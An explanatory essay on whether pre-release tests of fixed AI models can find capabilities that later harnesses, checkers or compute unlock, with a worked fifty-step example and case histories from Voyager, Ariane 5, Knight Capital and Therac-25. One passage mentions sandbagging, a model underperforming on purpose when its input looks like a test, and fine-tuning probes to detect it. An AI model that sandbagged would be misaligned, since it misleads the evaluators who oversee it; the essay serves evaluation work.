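# Unused capabilities in fixed AI models: can tests before release find what later infrastructure will make usable?

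## What it means for a fixed system to have a capability it cannot yet use

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes probabilities for what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training and then freezes. Before releasing a model, developers and outside evaluators test it, partly to learn whether it could help someone break into computers or build a weapon. Their results show how the model performed with the software, tools and amount of computing used in the test. After release, the weights can stay the same while other people write better software around the model, connect it to new databases, or pay for it to run longer. The model may then succeed at a task it failed in testing. People who work on AI evaluation disagree about whether testers could have known this in advance, and part of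 the disagreement is over what "capability" means.

### Model, harness and surroundings

A fixed model is a trained model whose weights no longer change. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes the usual commercial product as a fixed model wrapped in instructions, filters, tools and stored information. Lin separates three places where information can sit: the weights, the text the model is currently processing, and external stores such as databases and logs. A chatbot that greets a user by name a month after they gave it has typically read the name from an external store, and its weights have not changed. Lin points out that the same base model can therefore support very different systems, depending on how a company wraps and deploys it.

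The software closest to the model is the harness, also known as the scaffold. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for agents that operate computers, defines it as the scaffolding that makes a model an agent. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into six functions. The harness turns raw feedback into something the model can read, selects the instructions and history that go into the next input, manages retries and stopping, carries out the actions that the model proposes, stores memory between steps, and enforces permissions, budgets and checks. They write the agent as $H[M]$, a harness $H$ applied to a model $M$. AISafety.info's introduction to the term notes that fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, does not normally count as part of the harness because it alters the inside of the model.

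Complementary infrastructure is anything outside the fixed system that the system needs to exercise a capability. It includes the harness, data, machines, other agents and human working routines. For example, a harness can send a query to a laboratory robot only if somebody has built the robot.

Let $P(w,E,b)$ be the success rate on some task of a model with weights $w$, in surroundings $E$, with a budget $b$ of text or computation. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of surroundings and budgets that testers tried before release, and $\mathcal{L}$ the set available at some later date, the latent gap is

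$$G = \max_{(E,b)\in\mathcal{L}} P(w,E,b) \;-\; \max_{(E,b)\in\mathcal{T}} P(w,E,b).$$

Both terms use the same weights. The second term is the best tested result, so if a developer tries ten harnesses, only the best of the ten results counts. The gap cannot be negative as long as the old surroundings remain available, and it can grow from year to year even if the model does not change.

A latent capability is something a fixed system would do reliably in some attainable setting but does not do reliably in its present one. This definition needs a threshold for "reliably." *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success under a computing budget. It treats a task as practically impossible below a bound near zero and as dependably solved above a higher bound. Many tasks fall between the two bounds, and these are natural places to look for latent capabilities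 because the model already sometimes succeeds at them.

### A fifty-step task

Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that the model does each step correctly with probability 0.95, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 8%. Now suppose that a checker outside the model (a test program, a second model or a person) catches every error and allows one retry per step. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, and the whole task succeeds with probability $0.9975^{50}$, about 88%. The model has not changed and still errs on one attempt in twenty. For testers without a checker, the latent gap on this task is about 80 percentage points.

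The retries add few attempts, at most 2.5 on average over the 50 steps. To reach 88% without a checker, the developer would have to train a model with one-twentieth the error rate, 0.25% of steps instead of 5%.

It is generous, though, to assume that the checker never raises a false alarm, that every mistake is reversible, and that the second attempt is as good as the first. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the success rate drops to about 70%; if it catches half of them, to about 26%. The assumption about the second attempt matters even more. A model that repeats its mistake whenever it retries a step gains nothing from a perfect checker and stays at 8%. The checker's benefit thus depends on whether the model's errors are occasional slips or come from lasting gaps in its knowledge, which is a property of the weights. In practice, errors may also fall by less than a factor of twenty.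 AISafety.info estimates that a simple scaffold reduces errors by a factor of two or more on many types of task, and halving the error rate per step would raise the success rate on the fifty-step task from 8% to 28%.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Testers cannot tell from a score of 8% alone why it is low. They first have to rule out accidents. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a single failed item may reflect unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer, and treats capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar items. When the low score persists across such a group, four explanations remain.

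A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, in which case no attainable surroundings would make it succeed reliably and only further training would help. Or the testers may have elicited the ability poorly, by phrasing the task badly or leaving out examples that would have made the request clear, when the model had everything else it needed. The model may also have lacked infrastructure, such as the checker above. Finally, the model may have the ability but not show it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers worry about "sandbagging", where a model performs below its ability when its input looks like a test.

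Testers can tell these explanations apart by finding which change raises the score. If better wording is enough, the problem was elicitation. If the score rises only when they add a tool or a memory, the problem was missing infrastructure. To test for withholding, they can fine-tune a copy of the model. A sudden jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, though this evidence is indirect because the copy has different weights. If nothing raises the score, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but how much more likely depends on how much the testers have tried.

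Records of the test runs also help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measure how often an agent stops normally and hands over a result that an evaluator can score, whether or not the result is right. Low scores with many broken runs suggest a problem with the harness, or a poor match between harness and model, while low scores with clean runs leave the other explanations open. The two measures can disagree, since a run can earn credit on the task and still end abnormally. The explanations can also combine. If a model lacks a tool and has also been trained to refuse the task, removing either obstacle alone changes nothing, so a tester who tries one remedy at a time will wrongly conclude that the ability is absent.

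Missing infrastructure can be divided further into three kinds, according to what the testers could have done about it. In the checker example, a suitable test program may already have been on the internet, but the testers ran the model without it, to save money or because they had not heard of it. This infrastructure existed but was left out, and diligence would have been enough to find the gap. In the second case, no such program existed, but a person with an answer key could have marked each step by hand. Testers who guessed what was coming could then have simulated the infrastructure, slowly and on a small sample. In the third case, nobody had thought of cutting the task into steps that anything could check. Testers could not have listed this unforeseen infrastructure among their test conditions, so they would need either luck or a method that works without naming the infrastructure in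 advance.

### Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the system

Two descriptions fit the fifty-step example equally well. Either the model could do the task all along but lacked a checker, or the model could never do it and a new system, the model plus the checker, now can. The testers who reported "cannot do this task" made a mistake only under the first description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "power" among the many terms for dispositions, properties such as fragility that concern what a thing would do under certain conditions. In a long philosophical tradition, a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Philosophers have applied this conditional analysis to machine-learning models. On their account, a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions (prompt, settings, surrounding software)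 under which, reliably across many questions, its output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. The condition about explanation replaces "trying", and testers can check it without settling whether a model has intentions. For addition, they change one of the numbers and see whether the answer changes, then reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same.

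This gives the strongest case for locating the capability in the model. A model can have an ability that its surroundings don't let it show, just as a pianist on a train without a piano still knows how to play. When the same checker is used with two models, one that makes random slips and one that repeats its mistakes, their success rates are 88% and 8%. Since the checker is identical, the difference must come from the weights. The condition about explanation also answers the objection that almost any model would count as capable if a harness pasted the finished solution into the prompt. The outputs would be correct, but the best explanation for them would be copying.

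Real cases are less clear-cut than pasted solutions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models that build harnesses for weaker ones and concludes that a strong builder can partly substitute for the weaker model's own capability by reshaping the problem. The weaker model's share of the result is then a matter of degree. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, examines a further difficulty, the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, which relies on cases where someone would succeed if she tried but is unable to try. A model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt ever produced an attempt would be such a case. It might be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would hesitate to say that it has the ability.

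Jennifer McKitrick's "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003) gives the strongest argument on the other side. A key has the power to open a certain door only while the door has a lock that fits. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself has not changed. She calls a disposition extrinsic if one object can have it while a perfect duplicate lacks it. Copies of a model file are perfect duplicates, yet the copy with a checker completes the fifty-step task and the copy without one usually fails. On this view, the model gained the capability only when the checker was added, so the testers who had reported that it lacked the capability were right.

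*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from engineering. Because a model receives only what the harness puts into its input, and keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness feeds it back, they infer that error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Six leading models' scores fell within 4.9 percentage points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points when only the harness changed.

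That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks and to models of comparable strength, which keeps the differences between models small from the start. Over a wider range, the choice of model matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that within one harness, upgrading from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score on a software-repair test from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the harness moved the older model between 33.6% and 53.6%, but for Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.5 the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also claim that no model upgrade makes up for missing feedback. The fifty-step calculation contradicts this, since a model that errs on 0.25% of steps finishes all fifty without an error 88% of the time, with no checker.

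Philosophers who think that all dispositions are intrinsic can also explain the key example. Park (2017) replies in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* that an object has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. The key therefore keeps its disposition to turn locks of the right shape even if nothing else exists. Park argues that his definition is simpler than McKitrick's and fits that intuition better. David Lewis, whom Park counts as an ally, had noted in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things produce a response jointly when they meet. Experiments on models and harnesses fit this description well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark, so "a good harness" is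 an incomplete description in the same way as "a capable model".

Much of the disagreement about whether a model has a capability goes away once people specify the system around the model. A latent capability is a property of the weights. If a model would complete a task once someone added a checker, that is already true on the day of release, whereas whether it completes the task today depends on the whole system. Latent capabilities are the kind that matter before release, because the weights are what a developer hands over, but testers only ever observe whole systems. Some experimenters now account for this in their designs. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) pairs nine models with five harnesses and treats each of the 45 combinations as a separate system, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varies model and scaffold independently on one set of tasks so that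 readers can see the contribution of each.

### Gains that need no new base model

If the weights are fixed, any improvement must come from $E$ or $b$. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, classify such improvements with a view to regulation that reaches beyond the model. They define a non-model gain as an improvement that does not come from advances in the base model. They say that inference, systems and asset gains already occur, while embodiment, continual learning and diffusion may become important later.

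| Gain | What changes | Example | Do the weights stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Computation spent on each task | Longer or parallel reasoning | Yes |
| Systems | Tools, prompting, multi-agent harnesses, narrow fine-tuning | Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a model a code browser and a debugger and found an unknown security flaw | Yes, except under fine-tuning |
| Asset | Access to restricted data, expertise or hardware | A government's file of undisclosed software flaws | Yes, unless the owner trains on the data |
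| Embodiment | Sensors and moving parts | A model that directs a robot | Yes, unless the developer trains a special robot model |
| Continual learning | Knowledge gained during use | A model that updates itself from experience | Typically no |
| Diffusion | Number of deployed systems and their interactions | Failures that cascade through financial markets | Yes, for each model taken singly |

The taxonomy by Goemans and colleagues includes some gains that a fixed model cannot have. It counts fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The categories also overlap, since sensors and physical bodies appear under both restricted assets and embodiment.

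The types of gain also do not correspond one to one with the three situations of missing infrastructure. A larger computing budget is usually available at the time of testing, so inference gains go untested mostly because the testers chose not to spend the money. New harnesses can belong to any of the three. With restricted assets, the infrastructure exists and the testers know it does, but its owner will not let them use it. They can build a stand-in, such as an artificial set of secret flaws, but they cannot say how closely it resembles the real one. The conditions for diffusion are even harder to reproduce in a test, because they include thousands of other systems, many of which nobody has built yet.

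Goemans and colleagues also address the objection that the base model still limits what any harness or budget can achieve. Many impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They accept that the model still matters, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of performance, even if the highest level stays the same. That is a fair point about who can reach a capability, but the objection still holds for any particular model. It explains why the latent gap is a property of particular weights and has no single value for AI systems in general.

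Continual learning breaks the assumption of a fixed model. Goemans and colleagues explain that it typically requires the parameters to change over time, which often makes a model worse at older tasks, and that this is one reason current language models are largely static. For a model that did learn in this way, $w$ would become $w_t$, weights that depend on everything the model has processed since release. Tests before release would have measured only $w_0$. A later success could then come from an ability that was present but unused at release, or from one acquired afterwards, and the latent gap as defined above would no longer separate the two cases. A product that saves notes in an external store and reads them back may seem to its users to be learning, but its weights are the ones the testers had, and whatever it does with the notes falls within $P(w,E,b)$.

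## Case histories: features installed before the equipment they needed existed

Engineers sometimes build a function into a machine years before the equipment it needs exists. NASA, for example, launched the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977 to study Jupiter and Saturn, and Voyager 2 went on to pass Uranus in January 1986. Each spacecraft carried a Reed-Solomon encoder, which adds check symbols to data so that a receiver can correct errors. *Voyager Mission Telecommunication Firsts* (Posner, Rauch and Madsen, 1990) reports that the encoder was ready at launch but that the matching decoder on the ground became available only later, in time for Uranus. The encoder's output was therefore unusable for roughly eight years.

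A spacecraft is like a fixed model in that engineers can keep improving the equipment it works with, since half of its communication system stays on the ground. Posner and colleagues note that ground technology kept developing for the better part of fifteen years after Voyager's hardware design was final.

### How the code works

A radio signal from the outer planets arrives very faint, and noise flips some of its bits. Throughout the mission, Voyager protected its main data stream with a convolutional code, which sends two bits for every bit of data. For some purposes, the spacecraft first encoded the data with a second, outer code. At Jupiter and Saturn this was a Golay code, which adds 12 check bits to every 12 data bits.

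The Reed-Solomon code that replaced it has the label (255, 223), because each block holds 255 symbols, of which 223 are data. The encoder reads the data in symbols of 8 bits and collects 223 of them. It treats these as the coefficients of a polynomial $m(x)$, using a finite arithmetic with 256 elements, one for each possible symbol. It then multiplies by $x^{32}$, divides by a fixed polynomial $g(x)$ of degree 32, and uses the remainder $r(x)$ as the 32 check symbols:

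$$c(x) = x^{32}\,m(x) - r(x).$$

By construction, $g(x)$ divides $c(x)$ exactly. The decoder on the ground evaluates the received block at the 32 roots of $g(x)$ and accepts the block if all the results are zero. Otherwise, it uses the results to form 32 equations. Each wrong symbol adds two unknowns, its position and its correct value, so the decoder can repair up to 16 wrong symbols per block.

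The code corrects whole symbols, so eight wrong bits in one symbol do no more harm than one. This helps because convolutional decoders tend to make errors in bursts. Voyager also interleaved four blocks, sending one symbol from each in turn. A burst of 64 wrong symbols therefore puts 16 in each block, the most the decoder can repair.

Encoding is much easier than decoding. The encoder repeats one division by a fixed polynomial, whereas the decoder has to work out where the errors are. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, advises using something more powerful than an 8-bit microcontroller for the decoder. This difference in difficulty made it practical to fly the encoder first.

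With full blocks the overhead is 32/223, or about 14%. Other published figures are higher. A report by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the spacecraft for NASA, puts it at "about 20 percent", as quoted in the blog post *Advantages of Reed-Solomon codes over Golay codes*. Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications* also gives 20%. NASA's *The Voyager Uranus Travel Guide*, written before the encounter, gives 1,200 added bits for every 3,600 bits of general science data, or 33%.

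These numbers probably describe the same code in different data formats. The encoder adds 32 check symbols however much data the block holds, so the overhead rises as blocks get shorter, from 20% with 160 data symbols to 33% with 96. Voyager could transmit only at certain fixed rates, so some formats may also have included padding to reach one of them. The code's minimum overhead is therefore 14%, and 20% is plausible in practice.

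### Where the extra pictures came from

Posner and colleagues give the following error rates. The overheads cover only the outer code, because the convolutional code doubled the number of bits in every case.

| Coding | Used for | Outer overhead | Wrong bits after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | Images at Jupiter and Saturn | None | 5 in 1,000 |
| Convolutional and Golay | Other science data at key times | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
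| Convolutional and Reed-Solomon | The main radio link from Uranus onwards | 14% with full blocks | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Popular accounts often merge the first two rows. For example, *Advantages of Reed-Solomon codes over Golay codes* states that Voyager sent its Jupiter and Saturn images in Golay code, and describes the later change as a software upgrade. Posner and colleagues contradict both statements. One of them had worked on Voyager's communications since 1974, so their account is safer to rely on.

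The new decoder and the old encoder together made sending science data other than images much more efficient. According to NASA's guide, sending 3,600 bits of general science measurements per second required a transmission rate of 7,200 bits per second with Golay coding, but only 4,800 with Reed-Solomon. The error rate also fell by a factor of ten.

The encoder alone would have made Voyager's pictures cleaner but would not have let it send more of them. An uncompressed Voyager image has 800 lines of 800 pixels at 8 bits each, or 5.12 million bits. At Jupiter, about 25,000 of those bits arrived wrong, which scientists could tolerate because each error spoiled only one pixel. To send more images, JPL had to compress them. The compression program recorded the differences between neighbouring pixels, which shortened a typical image by 60%, but one wrong bit in such data can also corrupt the pixels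 that follow. A compressed image would have contained about 10,000 wrong bits at the old error rate, compared with about two with Reed-Solomon coding.

The encoder made compression usable, but the spacecraft had left Earth without the compression program. Ludwig and Taylor report that JPL finished the program after the Saturn encounter and loaded it into a backup computer on board. At Jupiter and Saturn that computer had been a spare, running the same software as the main one, so JPL gave up a safeguard to get the extra pictures. *Voyager Image Data Compression and Block Encoding* (Urban, 1987) puts the combined saving from parallel computers, compression and Reed-Solomon coding at over 50% of the transmission rates used at Saturn. That is consistent with compression reducing an image to 40% of its original bits and check symbols adding 14% to the compressed size, which brings the total to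 46% of the original.

How much of this counts as a latent capability depends on what we treat as the fixed system. If it is the hardware, the compression program is part of the surroundings, like a new harness around a model, and the whole saving was latent at launch. If it is the spacecraft as launched, including its software, then JPL changed the system by radio, and the saving on images required that change as well as the decoder. The second reading is stricter, and it makes the change look more like fine-tuning. On that reading, the gain in general science data is the cleaner example of a latent capability.

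The ground antennas improved too. According to Ludwig and Taylor, Voyager 2 could send 115,200 bits per second from Jupiter, and distance alone would have cut this rate to about 3,200 at Neptune. It actually sent up to 21,600, or 6.8 times as much. They call the comparison approximate because the spacecraft could transmit only at certain rates and the mission's priorities differed from planet to planet.

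Voyager 2 still had the transmitter it had carried since 1977, and most of the improvement came from collecting more of its faint signal. NASA widened its largest dishes from 64 to 70 metres, which gained 1.4 decibels on average (3 decibels is a doubling and 10 a factor of ten). At Goldstone in California, engineers then combined the signal from the 70-metre dish with those from two 34-metre dishes and from the Very Large Array, a group of 27 radio telescopes in New Mexico. This added another 5.6 decibels, almost a factor of four in bit rate. Together, the two steps gained 7 decibels, or a factor of five.

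### What the designers knew before launch

The engineers had worked out the encoder's purpose years before they needed it. In June 1974, Rice's *Channel Coding and Data Compression System Considerations for Efficient Communication* explained that compressed images needed a much lower error rate than uncompressed ones, and that the link then planned for Jupiter and Saturn could reach it only by cutting its transmission rate by as much as half. With the compression factor of about 2.5 that Voyager later achieved, halving the rate would have left a net gain of only 25%. Rice proposed adding a Reed-Solomon code around the convolutional one, and had already worked through a version with 8-bit symbols and 16 correctable errors, the same values later used in flight.

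Accounts of why JPL put the encoder on board differ in emphasis. Posner and colleagues say it was there to make image compression possible. Ludwig and Taylor call it experimental and say Voyager carried it specifically for the greater distances of Uranus and Neptune. In Meh's *Building the plane on the way up*, Ed Stone, the mission's project scientist, says the encoder was partly a backup in case the new high-frequency transmitters were not ready by the launch date. Without them, the spacecraft would have had to rely on a slower radio band. These reasons are compatible, and on each account the designers knew what the encoder did and what equipment it would need on the ground.

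They also had grounds to expect a long mission. NASA had officially committed only to Jupiter and Saturn, but a Voyager engineer writing for the IEEE Communications Society recalls that JPL meant the probes to last long enough to reach all four giant planets, and advertised a shorter mission to keep the estimated cost down.

The risk was real, since no decoder for the mission existed at launch and NASA might never have paid for one. But Rice had called the scheme straightforward and practical three years earlier, and the primary mission did not depend on it. Without a decoder, JPL would have lost only the weight and cost of a small circuit. Later retellings make the decision sound more daring than it was. EmbeddedRelated quotes a NASA tutorial in which JPL "gambled" that decoding methods and equipment would be ready by 1986.

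Posner and colleagues mention no trial of the encoder before launch. Rice's evidence consisted of calculated performance curves, which he offered as a basis for later simulations. Yet a test would have been easy to devise. An engineer could have fed the encoder a known block of data, calculated the 32 check symbols on an ordinary computer, and compared them with the encoder's output. To check the decoding, the engineer could have corrupted a few symbols and decoded the block in software. This could have taken hours, because the real decoder needed to be fast only to keep up with a live signal.

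Testers could therefore have simulated the decoder before it existed, because somebody had specified the function. They knew what to feed in, what should come out, and what was missing. This makes Voyager's encoder about as easy as a case can be for anyone trying to find latent capabilities. A developer who trains a language model has no such specification for most of what the model can do. Nobody installed its abilities one at a time, so there is no list of them to check for unused ones.

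Even here, the full system was to be rehearsed only three months before the closest approach to Uranus. NASA's guide describes a test planned for October 1985 in which the tracking stations, ground computers and flight team would practise the encounter. According to the guide, one of the two computers needed for compression had also lost 256 of its 8,192 memory locations. If the primary memory had lost another 512, JPL would have had to give up compression. A model's weights do not wear out as spacecraft hardware can while the equipment for a feature is being built, so time alone will not remove an ability that testers missed.

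### A remedy that nobody had planned

The same spacecraft is also a harder case. Early in the mission, one of Voyager 2's two radio receivers failed completely, and a short circuit left the other able to follow only a very narrow range of frequencies. According to NASA's guide, a command from Earth had to arrive within 96 hertz of the frequency to which the receiver was tuned, and a temperature change of a quarter of a degree Celsius was enough to shift that frequency by that much. The receiver was close to useless with a conventional transmitter on the ground.

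Posner and colleagues describe how engineers on Earth modelled the receiver's drift and built a transmitter that continuously changed its frequency to match, using a technique from planetary radar. This restored full command function, although nobody could repair the receiver itself.

Here the engineers recovered an ability that the receiver had been designed to have, so they at least knew what to aim for, but they had not planned how to recover it. Given a receiver with this fault and an ordinary transmitter, a tester before launch would have found that the receiver missed most commands and would have had good reason to judge it unusable. To see that it could still be used, the tester would have had to think of a transmitter that followed the drift. Engineers devised one only when the spacecraft was already in flight and they had no other receiver to use.

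### How often dormant features come into use

Voyager shows that a capability can lie unused for eight years and then work as its designers intended. We cannot estimate from it how often this happens, because people write histories of the dormant features that succeeded. A circuit that nobody ever needs is scrapped with its machine, and no engineering journal covers it. A record of twenty successes would look the same whether there had been forty such features or forty thousand. Failures in which forgotten code ran unexpectedly also get written up, but they are selected for being dramatic, so adding them does not make the sample representative.

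Voyager's encoder could easily have been forgotten. According to Meh, once the high-frequency transmitters worked, JPL could put off building a decoder until NASA had approved the extended mission. Had NASA refused, or had Voyager 2 broken down after Saturn, the encoder would have been just as capable, but almost nobody would have heard of it. To estimate how often dormant features come into use, somebody would have to list them for many machines at launch, before knowing which would succeed, and then track every one.

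## Case histories: built-in functions that ran when nobody expected them to

Voyager's engineers knew what their encoder did and were waiting to use it. A machine can also contain a function that its operators have forgotten or consider harmless, and a change elsewhere can then make it run. Investigators have described three such accidents in detail: the loss of a rocket in 1996, a trading firm's losses in 2012, and a series of radiation overdoses in the 1980s.

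### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About half a minute after lift-off, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that served no purpose after the rocket left the ground.

The rocket steered using an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes and accelerometers that measures how the rocket turns and moves. Before launch, the unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north, which it can do only while the rocket stands still. This step, called alignment, takes 45 minutes or more. On earlier Ariane rockets, a halt in the last seconds of the countdown could have forced the ground team to repeat alignment and miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode,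 which gave the ground equipment time to regain control. The feature was useful once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would share the same software. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Because the feature stayed in, the alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

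During that time it calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program held this value as a 64-bit number and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that a backup would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

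The engineers had looked for this kind of weakness by analysing every operation in the software that could cause an error, and had found seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed that these values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. The Board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against any flight path. If horizontal bias grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5.

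A test on the ground would have exposed the problem. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial accelerometer signals that matched the planned flight. Nobody did, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed the problem. The project had planned to connect the real units to these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model instead, because it considered the units already proven and the test electronics could not match their precision. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it would have been better to include the real units, even if the simulation was less accurate.

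There is good evidence, beyond hindsight, that a test would have prevented this accident. Investigators later ran the unit's software on a computer with data from the flight and reproduced the failure. In the terms used earlier for AI models, the missing surroundings existed, but the testers left them out of the tests.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and set out the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013) but neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them.

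The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg. While Knight used this function, a counter tracked the number of shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing called it.

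In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange prepared a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work.

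When the programme opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market even after the customer's order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started there too.

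The eighth server resembles a fixed model more closely than anything on Ariane does. Knight's technician had missed it, so its software stayed the same, but the rest of the firm changed the meaning of one of its inputs.

The disaster required two separate changes. If Knight had left the counter in place, Power Peg would probably have filled the 212 orders in an outdated way and then stopped. The broken function would have stayed unused if Knight had chosen a new flag. Someone who examined either change alone might reasonably have called it harmless.

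The SEC identifies several checks that could have caught the problem. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped, and would have required no knowledge of the programme that the exchange would launch seven years later. In 2012, a second technician could have compared the servers. On the morning of the failure, before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

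A rehearsal of the new programme could have exposed the fault only if it had included the eighth server. Knight's engineers could have simulated the new environment perfectly on the other seven and still missed the fault, because the system they tested would have differed slightly from the one they used.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients. No authority published a full official investigation like the one for Ariane. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits, correspondence and government records. They warn that they could learn little about how AECL developed the software.

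The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains that confusing the two was dangerous because X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times as strong. The machine fired this beam at a metal target to make X-rays, and a filter behind the target absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in another position, it could reach the patient without passing through the target and filter.

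The computer was supposed to keep the beam and the turntable matched. After the operator typed in a treatment, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the type of treatment during those seconds, the part of the program that set the beam could miss the correction, while another part moved the turntable to match it. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. In April 1986, the same sequence of keystrokes was entered for a second patient in Tyler, who also died.

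An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same error. Leveson and Turner describe how Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, discovered it after hearing about the accidents. His centre used a Therac-20 for teaching, and he had noticed that it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain sequences of corrections triggered the error. Separate electronic circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25 but decided not to duplicate all of its hardware protection, relying more on software for safety.

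AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining the figure. A company manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

A test that included quickly typed corrections would have revealed the error, but the tester would have had to know that speed mattered. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, but even he needed practice to type fast enough. It would have been easier to find out why the Therac-20 kept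 blowing fuses, but the investigator would then have had to ask what would happen without the protective circuits.

Reading the code could also find errors that ordinary testing was likely to miss. Leveson and Turner trace the last of the six accidents, in Yakima, Washington, to a different error, involving a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only if this counter was not zero, and added one to it several hundred times during setup. The counter was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start treatment with the turntable in the wrong place. If the button press came at a random moment, the chance of this was about 1 in 256. A tester who tried the operation 100 times would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed about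 770 attempts for a 95% chance of catching the fault. A programmer who knew the size of a byte could have found it by reading the line that increased the counter.

### What the tests had in common

In all three accidents, people relied on experience with the old use. Ariane 4's flight path kept the dangerous value from reaching its limit, so no number of successful flights could show that the alignment software would be reliable in a new use. Similarly, the Therac-20 ran its software with protective circuits, so its good record could not show whether the software was safe without them.

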